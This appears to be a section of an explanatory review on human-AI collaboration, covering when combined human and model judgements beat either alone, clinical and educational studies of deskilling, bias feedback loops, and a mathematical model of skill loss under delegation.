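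That formula applies only when accuracy is close to 50%, so it is unreliable for good classifiers. The paper also states that nearly perfect parties need almost uncorrelated errors, which contradicts the formula's threshold of close to 1 for them. The model's predictions closely matched the accuracy of combined judgements on two sets of images. Overlapping errors probably leave less to gain from combining judgements, but the exact threshold is doubtful. The limit also does not apply when a person and a model discuss a case and arrive at a new answer.

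### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

A natural way to settle a disagreement is to follow whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this cannot be relied on, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. Here are 120 invented lesions:

| Doctor's estimate of cancer | Model's estimate of cancer | Lesions | Malignant |
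|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 10 | 6 |

The doctor estimates a 90% chance of malignancy for 100 lesions, of which 90 are malignant, and a 30% chance for another 20, of which 6 are malignant. The doctor is therefore calibrated, and so is the model. Each classifies 104 lesions correctly. But following whichever is more confident classifies only 94 correctly, because it labels all 20 disputed lesions malignant. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result. The doctor and the model each misjudge a kind of harmless growth that the other identifies correctly, and neither's confidence estimates show this.

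The theorem covers decisions between two classes, judged only on accuracy. Each party gives a calibrated probability, and a fixed, non-random rule turns the probabilities into a decision. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the relationship between the parties' estimates and the truth. They proved that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except in ties at exactly 50%, which don't affect accuracy, and when another party is completely certain.

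When a calibrated party gives a probability of 0% or 100%, it is always right, so the other can safely defer to it. An estimate of 95% is not enough, since the 5% of cases where it is wrong might all be ones where the two disagree. This exception suggests having one party make all the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds everywhere, but a rule can still work well in a particular clinic. Records of the doctor's and the model's past answers, along with the correct diagnoses, would show that the disputed lesions above are benign, and a rule based on those records would get at least 114 right. Deferral systems learn from such records. It would also help if the doctor and the model made independent errors, but that is unlikely when they look at the same photograph.

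### Seven clinical studies

People who review a model's answer can look at the case again, so they have more information than two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues examined seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final decision. The last two columns below, p and q, come from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | p | q |
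|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Bleeding risk in the colon | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.10 |

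Clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven studies, the same three in which clinicians alone did better than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call the result in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes.

The counts from those four studies suggest instead that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own mistakes. They rarely gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but when the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and clinicians might be more willing to follow a real product with a known record.

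### Tests from 2026

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found clear synergy in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each participant managed a product's stock over many periods, deciding how much to order without knowing future demand. Unsold stock cost money, and unmet demand was a lost sale. Participants played three games, each with a different kind of help. The scores are profits on a scale where higher is better.

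| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model that sees the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Person who sees the language model's advice and reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People with the language model's advice scored about 11% higher than the model alone and 15% higher than the "human-only" baseline, in which people had the algorithm's advice but not the model's. They did best when they stepped in because the model had the situation wrong, for instance when it did not account for the fact that an order would never arrive. When people could only give the model occasional guidance, the results were no better than the model's alone. The paper's benchmark used fast, lightweight language models such as Gemini 3 Flash.

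An average gain doesn't show how many individuals benefited. Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so Baek and colleagues compared the distributions of scores in the two groups. If 70% of people with the model scored above some level that the model alone did not reach, but only 20% of people without it did, then at least 50% must have done better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. The researchers calculated that at least 30% to 60% of people benefited in this way, depending on the game.

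The results were less encouraging for judging AI systems' behaviour. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. They had 416 paid online raters answer them and took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. These verdicts were right on 62.5% of the questions, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect judge choosing between the two would have scored 78.0%. Some of this room for improvement exists because the researchers excluded question sets on which a test model was already more than 70% accurate.

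The researchers tried to achieve the gain in two ways. The first was to help the raters, either by showing them three possible answers with reasons or by splitting the question into parts and filling in the easier ones. Overall accuracy barely changed. The raters' accuracy rose on questions the AI got right, but fell from about 36% to about 21% on questions it got wrong. Their answers had become more like the AI's, so there was less to gain from combining the two. The forms of help were not randomly assigned, so other differences may have contributed.

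The other approach let a program choose between the AI's answer and the raters' on each question, as a deferral gate does. The researchers tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources. Even when they used the test results to pick the best program for each combination, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The confidence measures were too weak, as Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, and agreement among the raters was even less reliable.

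There is still too little evidence to say whether a doctor and a language model together beat either alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their pooled result is consistent with anything from a large loss to a huge gain. Doctors with a model scored about 5 points higher on diagnosis and treatment decisions, but a new study's result would be likely to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors with the model did not always beat it.

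### When the model is better alone

In the clinic example, a stronger model changes the doctor's task. Suppose a new model is right on 99% of type A lesions, 95% of type B and 90% of type C, while the doctor's accuracy stays the same. The model alone is right on 96.9% of lesions. If their errors are independent, the doctor is right and the model wrong for 46 of 2,000 patients, while the model is right and the doctor wrong for 294.

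The doctor's main advantage on type B, knowing the patient's history, disappears if a nurse can type the history into the model. The tendency of people and models to make different mistakes may last longer. In the AI safety experiment, the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, while the errors of the two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. A perfect judge choosing between a model and the raters would have been right on 78% to 79% of the test questions, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models.

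This is a reason to collect a person's judgement before they see the AI's answer. The person may still not use both answers well, as the heart-sound trial showed, but a program or a second person can compare them later, and the record shows how often the model is wrong.

Synergy may also be the wrong goal. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that synergy compares only accuracy, so a team can achieve it while performing badly, making worse decisions for some groups of patients, or taking far more of people's time. In the clinic with the new model, the doctor would read 2,000 photographs to correct at most 46 mistakes. That could be worthwhile if most of the mistakes were missed melanomas. If most were harmless moles called malignant, the clinic might prefer to have the doctor check only the lesions the model calls malignant, before anyone operates.

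## What people learn, and lose, by working with AI

The calculations so far assume that the clinic's doctor has a fixed accuracy on each type of lesion, but working with a model can change how well the doctor diagnoses without it. Studies of this change often mix up how well people perform with the AI, how well they perform unaided afterwards, and how well they judge when to rely on it.

### How one measure can rise while another falls

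Suppose the doctor at first follows the model on 80% of the lesions where only the model is right and on 40% of those where only the doctor is right. Over two years, the doctor learns to follow the model on types A and C and to decide type B alone. Because the doctor gets so little practice deciding type A alone, their unaided accuracy on it falls from 90% to 75%.

| | At the start | Two years later |
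|---|---|---|
| Doctor with the model | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Doctor alone | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Follows the model when only the model is right (*p*) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Follows the model when only the doctor is right (*q*) | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The clinic's results improve, and so does the doctor's judgement of when to rely on the model. But if the model went out of service, the doctor would now misdiagnose 490 of 2,000 patients instead of 310.

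The apparent benefit of AI can grow even as people do worse both with it and without it. In an example from Heydari, people's performance with the AI falls from 90 to 85 while their unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, so the AI's benefit appears to grow from 10 points to 15. Heydari adds that taking the AI away shows what people can do now, but not what they would have learned if they had never used it. Finding that out requires a comparison group without AI, which some of the best-known studies lack.

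### Studies that found a loss

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported the most cited case of deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after relying on a tool. They studied 19 endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, each of whom had done more than 2,000 examinations. According to The ASCO Post, four centres introduced an AI at the end of 2021 that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and then performed some examinations with it and some without. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in unaided examinations was 22.4% (145 of 648).

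The fall is too large to attribute to chance, but loss of skill may not explain all of it. According to The Hospitalist, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the AI, still below their unaided rate before it was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that such tools have raised detection in randomised trials, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%. Either the doctors had become much less observant even when using the AI, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

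People who work with AI can also fail to learn new skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 software developers did two tasks using a programming library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

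Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
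| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The groups are very small, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may have scored higher whichever approach they used. Those who asked only about concepts did about the same as the developers without AI.

A school experiment gives stronger evidence that the way an AI helps matters, because the researchers controlled how it helped. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students, in Turkey according to Knowledge at Wharton. During practice sessions, one group had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, another had a version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only its usual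 materials.

Students who used the ordinary chat earned practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those who used the tutor that gave hints earned grades 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chat scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had received hints did about as well as the group without AI, according to The Hechinger Report. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. The Hechinger Report adds that GPT-4's mistakes may have contributed to the harm, which would matter less with current models.

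A quarter of an hour with an AI can affect how well people work without it afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had online participants solve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning for the last three. Participants who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. This comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, a test that people with AI could pass without any skill. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a skill test beforehand, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%.

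In the repeat, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Missed practice and lower effort are more plausible explanations than forgetting how to do fractions in 15 minutes, especially since participants' pay did not depend on getting answers right.

Skill can also fade over much longer periods. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

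### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

A second colonoscopy study found no clear change. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a polyp-detecting AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

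| Doctors | Before | With the AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors appeared to keep part of their gain mostly because of who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the detection rates before and after were almost the same.

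The study is too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, or a rise to about 31%. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which might normally have improved their results, so the lack of change could mean they learned less than they otherwise would have. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps.

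Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI. If so, it is probably more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, but it would still harm patients wherever an AI is available only on some days.

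The clearest gains come from board games. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' moves was fairly stable until a strong AI program became freely available in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved most. The program is the likely cause, because a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues (2023) also found many more new openings in human games from 2018 to 2021, so players were not just copying a fixed set of moves.

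Chess players have gained too. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looked for concepts that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, uses and people do not know. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports that grandmasters could apply some of these concepts after seeing a few examples, and describes games as a rare case of people adopting strategies that machines discovered.

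At least one workplace shows a similar effect. Yao reports that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it arrived, although ordinary experience may explain some of the improvement.

### Effort, feedback and starting skill

Go and chess players must choose their own moves in competition and can use a program afterwards to see what they should have played. Yao points out that a chess computer replaces the opponent, not the player's training. A chatbot that solves a fractions problem replaces the student's practice. The school experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, because the same GPT-4 did harm when it gave answers and little or none when it gave hints.

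Yao looked for the same difference in the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. The practice website does not record AI use, so Yao measured likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, programmers with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less, unless they had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one such contest, those whose signs of AI use had grown the most beforehand tended to be on higher-scoring teams. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI alongside practice. The measure is ambiguous because programmers who are improving without AI also solve more problems at the first attempt.

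Feedback may also matter, as it seemed to in the re-analysis of human-AI teams. Go players can have a program rate a move within seconds, but endoscopists who miss a polyp usually never find out, so a decline in their skill can go unnoticed.

The effect of starting skill is less consistent. Yao describes a three-month trial with patent lawyers in which AI improved drafting quality. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group. Junior lawyers' average did not change, but more of them scored poorly or well. Microsoft (2025) reviews evidence from education and advises against introducing generative AI before students have mastered the basics. Yet weaker chess players gained more from computers than the best did. One possible reason is that a beginner at chess still has to make every move, while a junior lawyer can let the AI write the draft.

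### When people absorb a model's bias

People can also become more biased by working with a model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other. Glickman and Sharot say this is because AI systems tend to amplify the biases in their training data and because people perceive AI differently from other people. Participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

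A calculation shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose that half the lesions of some kind are malignant, that the photographs give no clue which, and that a doctor calls 53% of them malignant. A model trained to agree with the doctor's labels as often as possible does best by calling every one malignant. If the doctor then moves a fifth of the way towards the model, they will call 62% malignant. A model retrained on the doctor's new labels will again call every lesion malignant, and another move of a fifth takes the doctor to 70%. A colleague who also called 53% malignant would not have changed the doctor's rate.

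Models that train on a person's final decisions, as in skeptical learning, are vulnerable to this loop. A clinic can break it by training on biopsy results instead of doctors' opinions. Showing doctors the model's probability, such as 53%, instead of the verdict "malignant" would also remove most of the amplification.

AI advice can make people's judgements more alike even when it isn't biased. Yao describes a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which advice made each person more accurate, but people lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked. Groups working with the AI were far less effective than groups without it. When people review a model's decisions, this loss leaves fewer cases in which only the person is right, so they can correct fewer of the model's errors.

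### Skill and delegation over the long run

Most of these studies last from minutes to months. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to explore what might happen over longer periods. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of tasks they hand to an AI with skill S_AI. The two change together:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=S(1-S)\Big[(1-D)(1-S)-\delta\,D\,S\Big]$$

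$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\kappa\,D(1-D)\Big[(1-S)^2-(1-S_{AI})^2\Big]$$

In the first equation, the person learns from the tasks they do themselves and forgets in proportion to the share they delegate, at a rate set by δ. In the second, they delegate more when their own loss, (1 − S)², is higher than the AI's and less when it is lower, at a speed set by κ. The factors S(1 − S) and D(1 − D) keep S and D between 0 and 1.

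If the share of tasks delegated, D, stayed constant, skill would settle at (1 − D)/(1 − D + δD), whatever its starting point. With δ = 2, a person who always delegated 20% of tasks would end with a skill of 0.67, and one who always delegated half would end with 0.33.

When delegation responds to performance, there are two possible outcomes. A person who does worse than the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, until they have no skill and delegate everything. A person who stays ahead delegates less and less and ends with full skill. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, it lies at

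$$D=\frac{1-S_{AI}}{1-(1-\delta)S_{AI}}$$

With δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, a person of the same skill becomes dependent if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, the limit is one ninth. For a given human skill, a better AI lowers the share of tasks a person can start by delegating without becoming dependent. The damage can also go unnoticed for longer, since a person who never used AI would need more time to overtake a better AI.

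Huang and Vishnoi proved that anyone who starts below the AI's level eventually does worse than if they had never used it. The result depends on their assumption that practice alone makes everyone perfect in the end, so people outgrow any imperfect AI. The clinic's experienced doctor is right on 84.5% of lesions, and the stronger model from the previous section is right on 96.9%. If the doctor's accuracy has levelled off, relying on that model permanently gives more correct diagnoses, even as the doctor's own skill declines.

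The fall to zero skill also results from the model's simplicity. In a variant where people learn from studying the AI's answers, the low outcome rises, reaching half the AI's skill if this learning is as strong as the forgetting. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show qualitative patterns and have not fitted it to real people, though they explain how to do so. Its main prediction is that small early differences grow into large ones. The junior patent lawyers' scores moved towards both extremes, which fits that prediction, but one short trial is weak support.

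### Does the supervisor lose the skill that supervision needs?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may end up able to delegate work but unable to judge the results accurately. It argues that delegating deprives people of practice, so they lose the skill they need to supervise an AI that still needs supervision. The evidence for these steps is uneven.

Delegating a task means practising it less, almost by definition, but how much less depends on the system. Norwegian doctors still searched the bowel themselves while the AI ran. A reviewer who records an answer before seeing the model's answer gets practice on every case. Under deferral, the clinic's doctor keeps practising on type B but loses practice on type A.

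Lost practice clearly harms people who are still learning, at least when the AI does the work for them. The evidence about experts is thinner, consisting mainly of one observational study that found a loss of skill, one small study that found no clear change, and the case of the accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade.

The least tested step is whether judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap on questions about errors in code, which test the kind of skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs, but their quiz did not ask developers to catch an AI's actual mistakes. Some supervision needs no such skill. For example, a hospital can compare a model's answers with biopsy results, and a doctor can learn from those records which types of lesion to leave to the model.

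Spotting a mistake about one particular patient is different, as the clinic example shows. When the doctor was right on 90% of type A lesions, the model was wrong in about one in three of their disagreements on those lesions. After the doctor's accuracy fell to 75%, the model was wrong in only about one in seven. The doctor's objections became much weaker evidence of a model error, so a colleague would have good reason to ignore most of them.

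Models need less supervision as they improve, but a failure does more damage if nobody can take over. After the camera change that cut the model's accuracy on type A to 80%, a doctor who still got 90% right could have taken over those lesions, while one who got 75% right would have made more mistakes than the model.

The argument also relies on nothing replacing the lost practice, which is the condition organisations can change most easily. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests asking experts to explain their judgements in detail and giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability. The clinic could also have the doctor diagnose a random 10% of type A lesions without the model. If the doctor's answers were final, this would cause about six extra mistakes per 2,000 patients, because the doctor is right on 90% of these lesions and the model on 95%. Losing the skill would cause 180 extra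 mistakes per 2,000 patients seen while the model was out of service. The practice would prevent more mistakes than it caused if the model were unavailable for more than one patient in 30, provided that 120 lesions were enough to keep the doctor's accuracy at 90%. None of these studies measured how much practice is enough.
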